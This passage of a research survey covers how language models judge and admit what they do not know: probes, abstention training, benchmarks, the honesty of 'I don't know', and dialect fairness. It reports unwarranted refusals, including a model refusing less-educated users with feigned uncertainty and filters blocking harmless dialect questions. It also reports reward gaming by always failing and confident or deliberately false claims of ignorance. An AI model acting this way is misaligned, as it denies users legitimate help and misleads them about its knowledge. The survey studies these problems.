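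This is good evidence that a model's activations contain information about its own factual knowledge beyond the general difficulty of the question. However, the 5% advantage may overstate what a developer would gain in ordinary use. On questions selected because the models disagree, any sign of the other model's own success misleads the probe trained on that model's activations. This can happen only if those activations carry information specific to that model, so the conclusion still holds. AUROCs on these questions were also much lower than on the full sets.

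Ashuach and colleagues attribute the advantage to each model's retrieval of facts from memory, which fits the finding that the advantage grows through the network's layers. This explanation is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' results. One model may have stored a fact that another lacks, and a probe could detect that the model is recalling a fact without detecting whether that fact answers the question. Separating recall from correctness would require running the same comparison on associated errors alone.

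Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, suggests that probes may instead succeed by detecting the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu had four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The model's judgement usually matches the truth, so a probe could rely on either. The cases that distinguish the two are correct answers that the model confidently judges wrong and wrong answers that it confidently judges correct, such as 14 × 14 = 197.

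Lu computed the standard "correctness direction" by subtracting the average internal vector for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Lu did this in one subject, mathematics or films, and applied the direction to cases in the other where the model's judgement was wrong. In all eight comparisons, the direction followed the model's judgement, tending to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected. Lu also separated the part of the internal state associated with the model's judgement from the part associated with correctness. The judgement part carried over between the two subjects in every model, while the correctness part scored below chance every time.

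Probes can still be useful despite Lu's test, because the model's judgement is usually right and a probe that reflects it will usually be right too. The test also does not rule out signals of correctness that apply to only one kind of question. Such signals would fit an earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues, summarised in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), that probes for truthfulness carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail on very different ones. A developer could train a probe for a single task and get good results on average. But if the probe mostly reflects the model's own judgement, it will tend to miss errors the model would endorse when asked, such as a confident claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

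## Fine-tuning models to abstain, and how deployed models behave

Instead of using a separate detector, a developer can fine-tune the model itself on questions paired with the reply "I don't know". What the model learns depends on which questions get that reply. If they are mostly about obscure names, it may learn to decline questions about obscure names. Training on questions the model gets wrong may teach it something closer to the limits of its own knowledge, but the model may also learn an easier cue that often accompanies wrong answers.

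### How unfamiliar training examples set the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation of what a fine-tuned model does when it cannot answer. If the base model already links a training question to its answer, fine-tuning has an easy job. If no such link exists, the right answer is hard to learn, but the model can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of response such questions usually carry. The best response of this sort is

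$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where s_i is the target response (or the reward rule) for example i and the loss measures how badly P fits it. P_unf is the same for every question, so Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess". They predicted that a model would fall back on it whenever it met another unfamiliar question.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In both versions, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but in the second version, half were B and half were C. On those questions, a model that always splits its probability evenly between B and C has a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for an even spread over all four letters. Both fine-tuned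 models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% each for B and C.

An experiment with the trivia set TriviaQA applied the same idea to abstention. One model was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly gave that reply instead. A third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and its behaviour did not vary with unfamiliarity. For a model to abstain more on unfamiliar questions, its training therefore had to pair "I don't know" with questions the base model could not answer.

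The same happened under reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its own outputs. When a right answer earned 2 points and either a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it abstained. A random guess among four options averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Under the second rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%, so this is the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks.

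Fine-tuning a model to write longer texts usually requires a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is. If the claims this network could not check during training mostly had high scores, it will later give high scores to invented claims. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on text that Llama 2 itself had written, since Llama 2's statements about subjects it does not know are mostly false and have low scores. In biographies, 64% of claims were true with this reward model, 53% with one trained on GPT-3.5's text, and 47% without reinforcement learning. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model without reinforcement learning described a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with Kang and colleagues' reward model wrote only that the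 show was a series of short films with puppets.

Despite the paper's title, Kang and colleagues measured how poorly the base model answered a question, not how far the question was from the training data. They gave the model a few worked examples followed by the question. For TriviaQA, the unfamiliarity score was the number of wrong answers among 12 samples. For MMLU, it was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. "Unfamiliar" therefore means that the model doesn't know the answer, so the plain question about Brenda Johnston's birthplace would count as unfamiliar and the slang question about France's capital as familiar.

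The labels in these experiments therefore mark missing knowledge, but the results do not show which cue the fine-tuned model uses to predict them. A weak response to the name would identify most of the questions that the base model gets wrong. It would miss errors about familiar names, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, and the refusal tuning by Cheang and colleagues did fail on errors of that kind. Kang and colleagues average over both kinds of error and leave partly familiar questions to future work.

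### R-Tuning: labelling the model's own failures

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, also used the model's mistakes as labels. The base model first answers every question in the training set. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set. Fine-tuning then uses the correct answers for both sets, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. At test time, the model answers and then completes the sentence "I am". A variant sorts the questions without using correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question and puts the half of the questions with the most varied answers into the uncertain set.

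The main measure was average precision, which is high when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. With LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, the set of factual relations that Seo and colleagues later examined, R-Tuning scored 94.4 and ordinary fine-tuning 94.0 on subject areas covered in training. On new areas the gap was much larger, 77.3 against 64.1. But with the 7-billion-parameter model, R-Tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the new areas, 74.6 against 78.1.

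Zhang and colleagues also tested models on unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises or made-up concepts. R-Tuning's models refused 87–99% of them, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused 1–35%. These refusals are weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model could refuse such questions just by recognising their style, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

R-Tuning measured the perplexity of each question in its training sets under the base model, and the uncertain questions had the higher average in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was sometimes large, as with LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where the average was 116 for uncertain questions and 22 for certain ones. GPT-3.5, a different model, also gave more varied answers to the uncertain questions in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model trained on these labels could therefore reduce its loss by learning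 to answer "unsure" to strange or generally difficult questions. Although the labels come from the model's own errors, R-Tuning does not distinguish learning this from learning to recognize when the model lacks a fact.

### Rewarding agreement between an answer and a self-report

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models directly for self-knowledge. They gave a model each trivia question in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered the question, and in the other it answered only yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The reward depended on both replies.

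| | "Yes, I know" | "No, I don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Direct answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on agreement between the two replies, a model could maximize it by failing every question and always saying no. When Park and colleagues tried that reward, the model started to answer "I don't know" to everything. Under the combined reward, a model never gains by giving up a right answer.

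Park and colleagues trained the model with a method they call ESMA. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on the paired questions, shifted the model towards the better copies, and repeated the process. Ordinary training is awkward here because it computes how each weight should change from a single run of the network, while the reward depends on two runs.

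They measure self-knowledge by how differently the model replies when it is right and when it is wrong:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{right})\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0, whatever its accuracy. In the table, the two middle columns follow from the paper's figures for accuracy, yes replies and errors among them.

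| Model | Direct answers right | Yes when right | Yes when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after ESMA | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

When asked whether it knew the answer to a trivia question, Gemini 3 Flash replied "yes" for 88% of the questions it then got wrong. After training, the much smaller Qwen model separated its right and wrong answers better, but it still replied "yes" for almost a third of the questions it got wrong. Where it replied "yes", 30% of its answers were wrong, down from 54% before training.

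The researchers then tested consistency with a third format, not used in training, that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They counted a question as consistent only if that response, the earlier yes or no, and the correctness of the direct answer all agreed. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of consistent questions rose from 29% to 60%, so the model had learned more than how to reply to one prompt.

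The evidence for transfer across languages is weaker. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained only on English questions, improved its d′ from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. But it answered only 2–8% of the questions correctly in these languages, and the published figures imply that in Chinese it still labelled about 97% of the questions it got wrong as ones it knew. The Chinese result counts against the simple account that training on English teaches the model to label anything that looks different from the training questions as unknown.

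Park and colleagues also used a set of questions about invented events to try to rule out familiarity. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the answers to half of them, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the invented events was 0.65, compared with 0.20 without ESMA, and they conclude that the model consults its own knowledge. But the questions whose answers the model had learned were also the ones it had seen in fine-tuning, so it could have answered yes because a question looked familiar. The model also hardly ever answered yes. Its replies matched its correctness on 48.97% of the questions, while a constant "no" would have matched on 48.91%. If these figures and the d′ of 0.65 describe the same run, the model answered yes to fewer than one question in a thousand, so the 0.65 is based on very few yes answers.

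Their comparison with R-Tuning has the same weakness. After R-Tuning, average precision on its own task rose from 14.7% to 92.8%, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which Park and colleagues take to mean that good abstention does not bring self-knowledge. The tuned model's yes-or-no replies matched its correctness on 78.48% of questions, and a constant "no" would have matched on 78.81%. R-Tuning had trained the model to judge an answer it had just given, and when asked before answering, it nearly always said no. The negative d′ is therefore poor evidence of how well it could distinguish what it knew from what it didn't. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, is a more informative comparison. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's d′ from 0.20 to 0.70, and ESMA raised it to 0.93. Much of the gain therefore comes simply from rewarding self-reports.

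The study's strongest results do not show whether the models learned to detect missing facts. After ESMA, the Qwen models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75. Brzezinka's familiarity probe, which was trained only to separate famous names from invented ones, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76. The models and questions differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the probe's result shows that familiarity alone can produce an AUROC of about 0.75.

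### Questions that no model should answer

Models should also decline some questions for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and sorted them into six groups:

- questions to which nobody has an agreed answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer has changed since the model's training data ended
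- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions whose context lacks a key detail
- questions whose intent is unclear

In one example, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and nobody can calculate the dose without knowing the dog's weight.

The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Pointing out the problem or expressing uncertainty also counted as abstaining. A language model marked the responses, and its marks matched those of human markers 88% of the time. The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several sizes of Llama, all well behind current models. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on medical cases with details missing. Llama's recall was almost the same at 405 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

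Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects of the reasoning training. The researchers made some of these questions by taking a school mathematics problem and deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. As the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

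The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem has a solution, but the models fail to abstain when it has none. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward causes this failure, since rewarding only correct final answers gives the model no incentive to abstain. In a family of models with a published checkpoint for each stage of training, abstention dropped after the stage that used such rewards. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

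AbstentionBench can't show whether a model abstains because a question is unfamiliar or because it lacks a fact, since only the group of questions with outdated answers concerns facts that the model lacks and others have. It does show that neither recognizing unfamiliar questions nor recognizing missing facts would be enough to tell a model when to abstain. A school problem with its numbers deleted resembles thousands of others, so a distance score would not flag it, and there is no fact to look up that would supply the numbers.

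### Error and abstention rates in 2026

The clearest current figures for leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its net score rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unchanged by abstentions, so a model that gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. The best models scored slightly above 0 on the first version in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

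Accuracy and net score together give the share of wrong answers. The remainder consists of abstentions and partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The first three rows come from earlier rankings by Artificial Analysis, which may have used different questions, so comparisons with them are tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have improved mainly by knowing more. It abstains about as often as its predecessor, and when it does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, showed the same pattern. It ranked first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did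 not have the right one, according to the news report *Behold Mythos!*.

The two Gemini models differ in the opposite way. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but Artificial Analysis' figures imply that the newer one answered 22% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 40% for the older one. If the additional abstentions had been spread randomly over the questions the older model answered, accuracy would have dropped by about 11 points instead of one. Whatever signal the newer model uses to decide when to abstain is therefore closely related to its errors, at least on these questions.

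Developers can also change how readily a model abstains without making it better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right and more wrong answers, with about the same net score. In tests, Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

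A low hallucination rate can be misleading too. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. On an earlier ranking, a model with about a billion parameters led with 1%. Such small models can store few facts, and they get low rates by declining most of the questions they cannot answer.

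### Reporting the two difficult cells separately

All these benchmark figures combine questions that a familiarity rule would handle correctly with questions that it would not. An invented example shows how much that can hide. Of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, 450 are familiar and known to the model, 450 are novel and unknown, 50 are familiar but unknown, and 50 are novel but known. One model abstains on 90% of novel questions and 10% of familiar ones. Another abstains on 90% of the questions it can't answer and 10% of those it can. When they don't abstain, both models answer known questions correctly and unknown ones incorrectly.

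| | Abstains when unfamiliar | Abstains when the fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| All questions: abstentions | 50% | 50% |
| All questions: net score | 32 | 40 |
| Familiar but unknown: abstentions | 10% | 90% |
| Novel but known: abstentions | 90% | 10% |

The overall abstention rates are identical, and the eight-point gap in net score could have many causes, but the last two rows show clearly which rule each model follows.

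To run this test on a real model, researchers would first establish what the model knows by asking each question in several wordings and telling it to answer every time. They would then need a measure of familiarity that does not depend on the model's errors, such as a distance score or a count of how often the name occurs in a large corpus. Kang and colleagues' score would not work, because it defines unfamiliar questions as the ones the model gets wrong. After both steps, the researchers would let the model abstain and count the refusals in each cell.

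Cheang and colleagues nearly ran half of this test. They found that their tuned model declined questions that had led to associated errors no more often than questions it could answer. The other half would require little new material. Researchers could take questions that a model reliably answers and rewrite them in slang, with typos or in another language. They could then keep the versions the model still answers correctly when told to answer, and count how many of those it declines when allowed to abstain.

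## Whether abstaining on unfamiliar questions is an honest admission of ignorance

A system that abstains on questions far from its training data might reply "I don't know" when someone asks in slang for France's capital, even though its model would have answered "Paris". The reply is literally false, but it is less clearly dishonest, because nobody built the system to deceive and people often say "I don't know" to avoid answering.

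### What the sentence claims

Literally, "I don't know" means that the speaker lacks the answer or, in the case of a language model, can't reliably give it.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the phrase "honest admission of ignorance", and much of the debate concerns the knowledge norm of assertion, the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* credits Timothy Williamson with a fuller defence of the norm and cites Peter Unger (1975) for the supporting observations, such as that someone who makes a flat statement and then concedes "I don't know" has in effect taken it back. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (Hinchman 2013) describes another argument, that someone who knows only that a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win should not tell its owner "Your ticket's a loser", even if that turns out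 to be true.

The knowledge norm requires speakers who say "I don't know" to know that they lack the answer. *Can the Knowledge Norm Co-Opt the Opt Out?* says the norm appears to give wrong verdicts about this phrase. The paper defends the norm by arguing that speakers usually say "I don't know" to opt out indirectly of the responsibility to answer, much as they say "I can't say", rather than to report literally what they know.

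On that reading, a system that says "I don't know" to an unfamiliar question is mainly declining to answer, as its developer intended. But a speaker can decline to answer and lie at the same time. After Cain kills his brother Abel, God asks him where Abel is, and Cain replies "I know not". He is avoiding the question, but he is also lying.

Philosophers also disagree about whether chatbots can assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* treats them as "proto-assertors". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most researchers on the question hold a chatbot's owners responsible for its statements, but argues that people cannot help attributing responsibility to the chatbot itself. With a distance threshold, the developer's responsibility is fairly clear, since the developer chose both the threshold and the sentence shown when a question exceeds it. A developer who knows from tests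 that the sentence is often false and keeps it is misleading users.

### Three standards

In an honest abstention, the statement should be true, the signal that produces it should track the lack of knowledge, and the user should not misunderstand why the system declined. Published definitions of honesty for AI systems differ in which of these three standards they include.

Some definitions of honesty concern only whether the model abstains on the right questions. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, base theirs on Confucius and call a model honest if it answers the questions it knows and admits when it does not know. They can't observe knowledge directly, so they infer it from whether the model's answers are correct. *BeHonest* (2024) similarly measures the share of questions that a model either knows and answers correctly or does not know and declines. Under both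 definitions, a correct abstention counts in the model's favour whatever caused it.

Other definitions of honesty require a model to have some awareness of its own state. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the most widely accepted definitions combine awareness of what one knows and doesn't know (self-knowledge) with faithful expression of that knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification, so a model can be right most of the time and still be dishonest. More strictly, Seo and colleagues count only information about the model as self-awareness, and exclude information about the question, such as its topic or format. In their view, a self-aware model should recognise that it knows a particular fact even in an unfamiliar domain. A distance computed with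 a separate embedding model is information only about the question, so it would not count as self-awareness under their definition.

Some claims of ignorance are false by design. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, tells them not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding, but it makes some exceptions. If a user tries to find out whether certain chemicals combine into a weapon, the recommended reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications", which OpenAI calls a lie of omission.

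An abstention can fail all three standards without being a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. The benchmark counts evasive replies separately from lies, so it would most likely class "I don't know" as evasion, even from a model that consistently answers "Paris" when asked plainly.

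### Applying the standards to a distance threshold

In the earlier two-group example, a model answers 80 of 100 near questions and 40 of 100 far ones correctly. The table shows the results if the system says "I don't know" to every far question, assuming for simplicity that a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact.

| | Model has the answer | Model lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Far: system says "I don't know" | 40 false claims of ignorance | 60 true claims of ignorance |
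| Near: system answers | 80 right answers | 20 confident errors |

This system does fairly well on Yang and colleagues' measures. Its prudence score, the share of unknown questions it declines, is 60/80, or 75%. Its over-conservativeness score, the share of known questions it declines, is 40/120, or 33%. Their honesty score is the average of the prudence score and 100% minus the over-conservativeness score, which comes to 71%. This equals the AUROC of 0.71 from the earlier example because the two formulas are the same for a score with only two values. A system that always or never abstains gets 50% on this score. The system gets 70% on *BeHonest*'s measure, compared with 60% for answering everything.

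However, only 60 of the 100 statements are true. The system declines every far question, and the signal tracks ignorance across the whole test but not among those questions. A developer who knows that the system would get 60% of far questions wrong has much weaker evidence about any one of them than a lottery player has that their ticket will lose. Under the knowledge norm, the system should not make any of the 100 statements, including the 60 true ones.

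If the developer then trains the model until it can answer all 100 far questions, the distances computed with a separate embedding model will not change. The system will therefore still output "I don't know" for all 100, and each of these statements will be false.

A distance based on the model's own activations could change with that training, which brings it closer to self-knowledge. But activation-based distances can also depend on how a question is worded. Brzezinka found that familiarity probes trained on questions about people were less accurate on questions about cities, mainly because the Polish prompts began with a different question word. When questions about cities and writers had the same opening, the AUROC for cities recovered to at least 0.999 at every model size.

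A good signal of what a model doesn't know has to distinguish between nearly identical questions. In an example from OpenAI's guidance, someone asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a 32-character string that a fixed procedure computes from it. The hash of "hello" is common in programming tutorials, so a model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the guidance recommends replying "I'm not sure" and suggesting a dedicated tool. A distance score would barely separate the two questions because they differ by only one word.

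A system that sometimes says "I don't know" gives the impression that it knows whenever it answers. In this example, the 20 confident errors make up 20% of its answers, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones.

### How the cost of errors changes the verdict

Whether the threshold is worth using depends on how bad a wrong answer is. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a simple scoring rule for training: 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". For the 200 questions, the totals are

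$$S_{\text{answer all}} = 120 - 80\lambda, \qquad S_{\text{decline far}} = 80 - 20\lambda$$

and declining everything scores 0. The threshold does better than answering everything if λ is above 2/3, and better than declining everything if λ is below 4.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer everything | Decline far questions | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
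| 3 | −120 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | −600 | −100 | 0 |

In a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does little harm, the system should answer every question. For drug doses, even the 80% accuracy on near questions is too low, so the system should decline every question or look up the answer. The threshold, which has the system answer near questions and decline far ones, is the best of these three options when the user needs a chance of being right between 40%, the accuracy on far questions, and 80%. A system that declined exactly the questions it would get wrong would score 120 whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

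This calculation treats a false "I don't know" as costing only the lost answer. It may cost more, for instance if the user concludes that the information is hard to find. With an additional charge c for each false claim, the threshold's score falls by 40c, and it does better than answering everything only if

$$\lambda > \tfrac{2}{3}(1 + c)$$

When c is 1, the penalty for a wrong answer has to exceed 1.33 instead of 0.67. The developer could avoid this charge without having the model answer more questions, because the charge applies to the false claim and not to declining.

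OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking alone does not determine whether a model should answer the 100 questions far from the training data. If it gave a hedged guess to each, 40 would be right, which is better than no answer, and 60 would be wrong, which is worse. The decision depends on how much better or worse those outcomes are.

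### Caution, and how people judge what they know

Declining can be right even when the model knows the answer, and this is the best defence of the threshold. A developer who has tested a system only on ordinary questions has little evidence about its accuracy on strange ones. Similarly, an engineer can reasonably refuse to approve a bridge for loads outside the tested range, even if the bridge would have held. In the example, declining the far questions reduces the error rate among the answers from 40% to 20%.

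People also rely on familiarity to judge whether they know an answer. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that one knows an answer before recalling it. According to the cue-familiarity account, this feeling comes from how familiar the question's terms are. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tested this in 1992. People practised arithmetic problems, then decided very quickly whether they could recall an answer or would have to calculate it. The more often they had seen the numbers in a problem, the more likely they were to choose recall, even when a changed operation made the answer new.

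According to Asher Koriat's accessibility account, which Seo and colleagues draw on, the feeling of knowing comes from what a search of memory brings up. The feeling is stronger when more information comes to mind, and when it comes more easily and vividly. Some of that information can be wrong. A person who strongly associates Obama with Chicago may feel sure they know where he was born, and language models make the same kind of error.

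If someone says "I don't know" because a question sounds unfamiliar, we don't normally call them dishonest, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a language model.

One reply is that caution justifies declining to answer, but not giving a false reason for declining. An engineer who is cautious about a bridge says "I can't approve this" without claiming that it would collapse. The developer could likewise keep the model's threshold for abstaining and change what the model says when it abstains.

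The comparison with people also has two weaknesses. A person who says "I don't know" because of a misleading feeling usually believes it and is sincerely mistaken. A threshold triggers the statement without any such belief, and the developer may know that 40% of these statements are false. A person's feeling of knowing also depends on their memory, so it usually changes when they learn the answer, whereas a question's distance from a fixed reference set stays the same when the model learns the answer.

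People can also go beyond their first impression. Seo and colleagues describe a rapid, unconscious evaluation of candidate memories, within 300–500 milliseconds, followed by conscious checks of whether the result is consistent with other knowledge. A system that applies a threshold before the model runs has no equivalent of these later checks. It could instead let the model draft an answer and check the draft before deciding whether to abstain, which would take some extra computation.

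### What the refusal should say

The wording determines which claim has to be true. The table compares three replies to the 100 far questions.

| Reply | What it claims | True how often |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | The model lacks the answer | 60 of 100 |
| "I'm not reliable enough on questions like this to answer." | Accuracy on such questions is too low | 100 of 100, if the user needs more than 40% accuracy |
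| "This question is unlike those I was tested on." | The question is far from the test questions | 100 of 100, if the reference set is the test set |

The last reply describes most accurately what the threshold measured. It makes no claim about the model's knowledge, so the 40 questions the model could have answered do not make it false. But it is true only if the developer tested the system on the reference set. If the reference set is a sample of news articles from fine-tuning, the reply gives a false reason too.

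This reply also encourages the user to rephrase. If the person who asked about France's capital in slang tries again in plain English, the system answers "Paris". But if the slang question was about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, plain wording brings it under the threshold, and the system confidently gives the wrong answer, "Portland". An accurate reason for declining can therefore lead the user to an error that "I don't know" might have prevented.

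OpenAI recommends that a model say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has a guess that could easily be wrong. A system that applies a threshold before the model produces anything cannot follow this advice, because it has not yet checked whether the model has a guess. OpenAI also recommends giving a specific reason for not answering. If a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model should say that the label is hard to read and ask for the drug's name. OpenAI marks a bare "I can't answer that" as a violation.

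When researchers measure honesty, they often ignore differences between the reasons a model gives for abstaining. Yang and colleagues count "I'm not able to" and "I'm not familiar with" as the same kind of response, so a model's score would not improve if its developer replaced a false reason with an accurate one.

### Dialects and less-used languages

A reference set made up mostly of standard written English would probably put many questions in dialects and other languages beyond the threshold. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often that happens. The nearest evidence comes from *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which reports that language identification tools wrongly classified tweets by African Americans as non-English more often than tweets by white people. The difference persisted in a sample of 20,000 tweets after the researchers controlled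 for message length. A system that used one of these tools to screen out unfamiliar prompts would produce the same inequality.

Refusing an unfamiliar question is a false claim of ignorance only if the model could have answered it. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), researchers hired speakers of African American English to rewrite questions in their dialect, and models' performance fell by a little over a tenth on average. With that drop, a model that got 80% of the original questions right would still get about 70% of the rewritten ones right. If a distance threshold made it refuse every rewritten question, about 70% of those refusals would be false claims of ignorance.

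The share could be even higher for some current models. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 systems on standard and Iraqi Arabic, and report that most score 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi part. But only the Iraqi part includes a difficult test of extracting details from official letters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 84.4 across the three automatically marked Iraqi tests and scored 53.7 on one of them, the letters. It must therefore have averaged more than 99 on the other two, which test comprehension of the dialect and knowledge of Iraq. On those two tests, a threshold that rejected Iraqi wording would withhold almost only correct answers.

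One system in the study, Claude Fable 5, refused questions because of the dialect, but it didn't say "I don't know". Its safety filter wrongly classified 6 of 50 comprehension questions as prohibited cybersecurity content, though they asked for the meaning of everyday words such as *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"). It refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems refused nothing at all. Claude answered nearly all the remaining comprehension questions correctly, so it could probably have answered these six too.

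How often models wrongly reject math problems in other languages depends on the prompt. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated solvable and unsolvable problems into French and Greek. When the prompt allowed models to declare a problem unsolvable, Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. Under the ordinary prompt, the Qwen3 models wrongly rejected fewer in Greek than in English. A rejection counts as wrong if the problem has a solution, even if the model would not have found it. Gemma solved 61.3% of the solvable problems in English and 56.5% in Greek, so some of the extra rejections may have replaced wrong answers.

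Models can also refuse some users more often than others because of how those users are described. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short biographies of imaginary users before the same multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus, a 2024 model, refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and said it did not want to guess. Yet Claude answered questions it refused in this way correctly for other users, so it was expressing uncertainty it did not have and refusing because of the user's background.

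Other studies have found fewer refusals for prompts in less common languages and dialects. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), phrasing prompts in African American English or Singlish, Singapore's English dialect, lowered refusals, and the rate for political prompts fell from 8.2% to nearly zero. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to make hateful text harmless and found false refusals much more common in Spanish than in Chinese.

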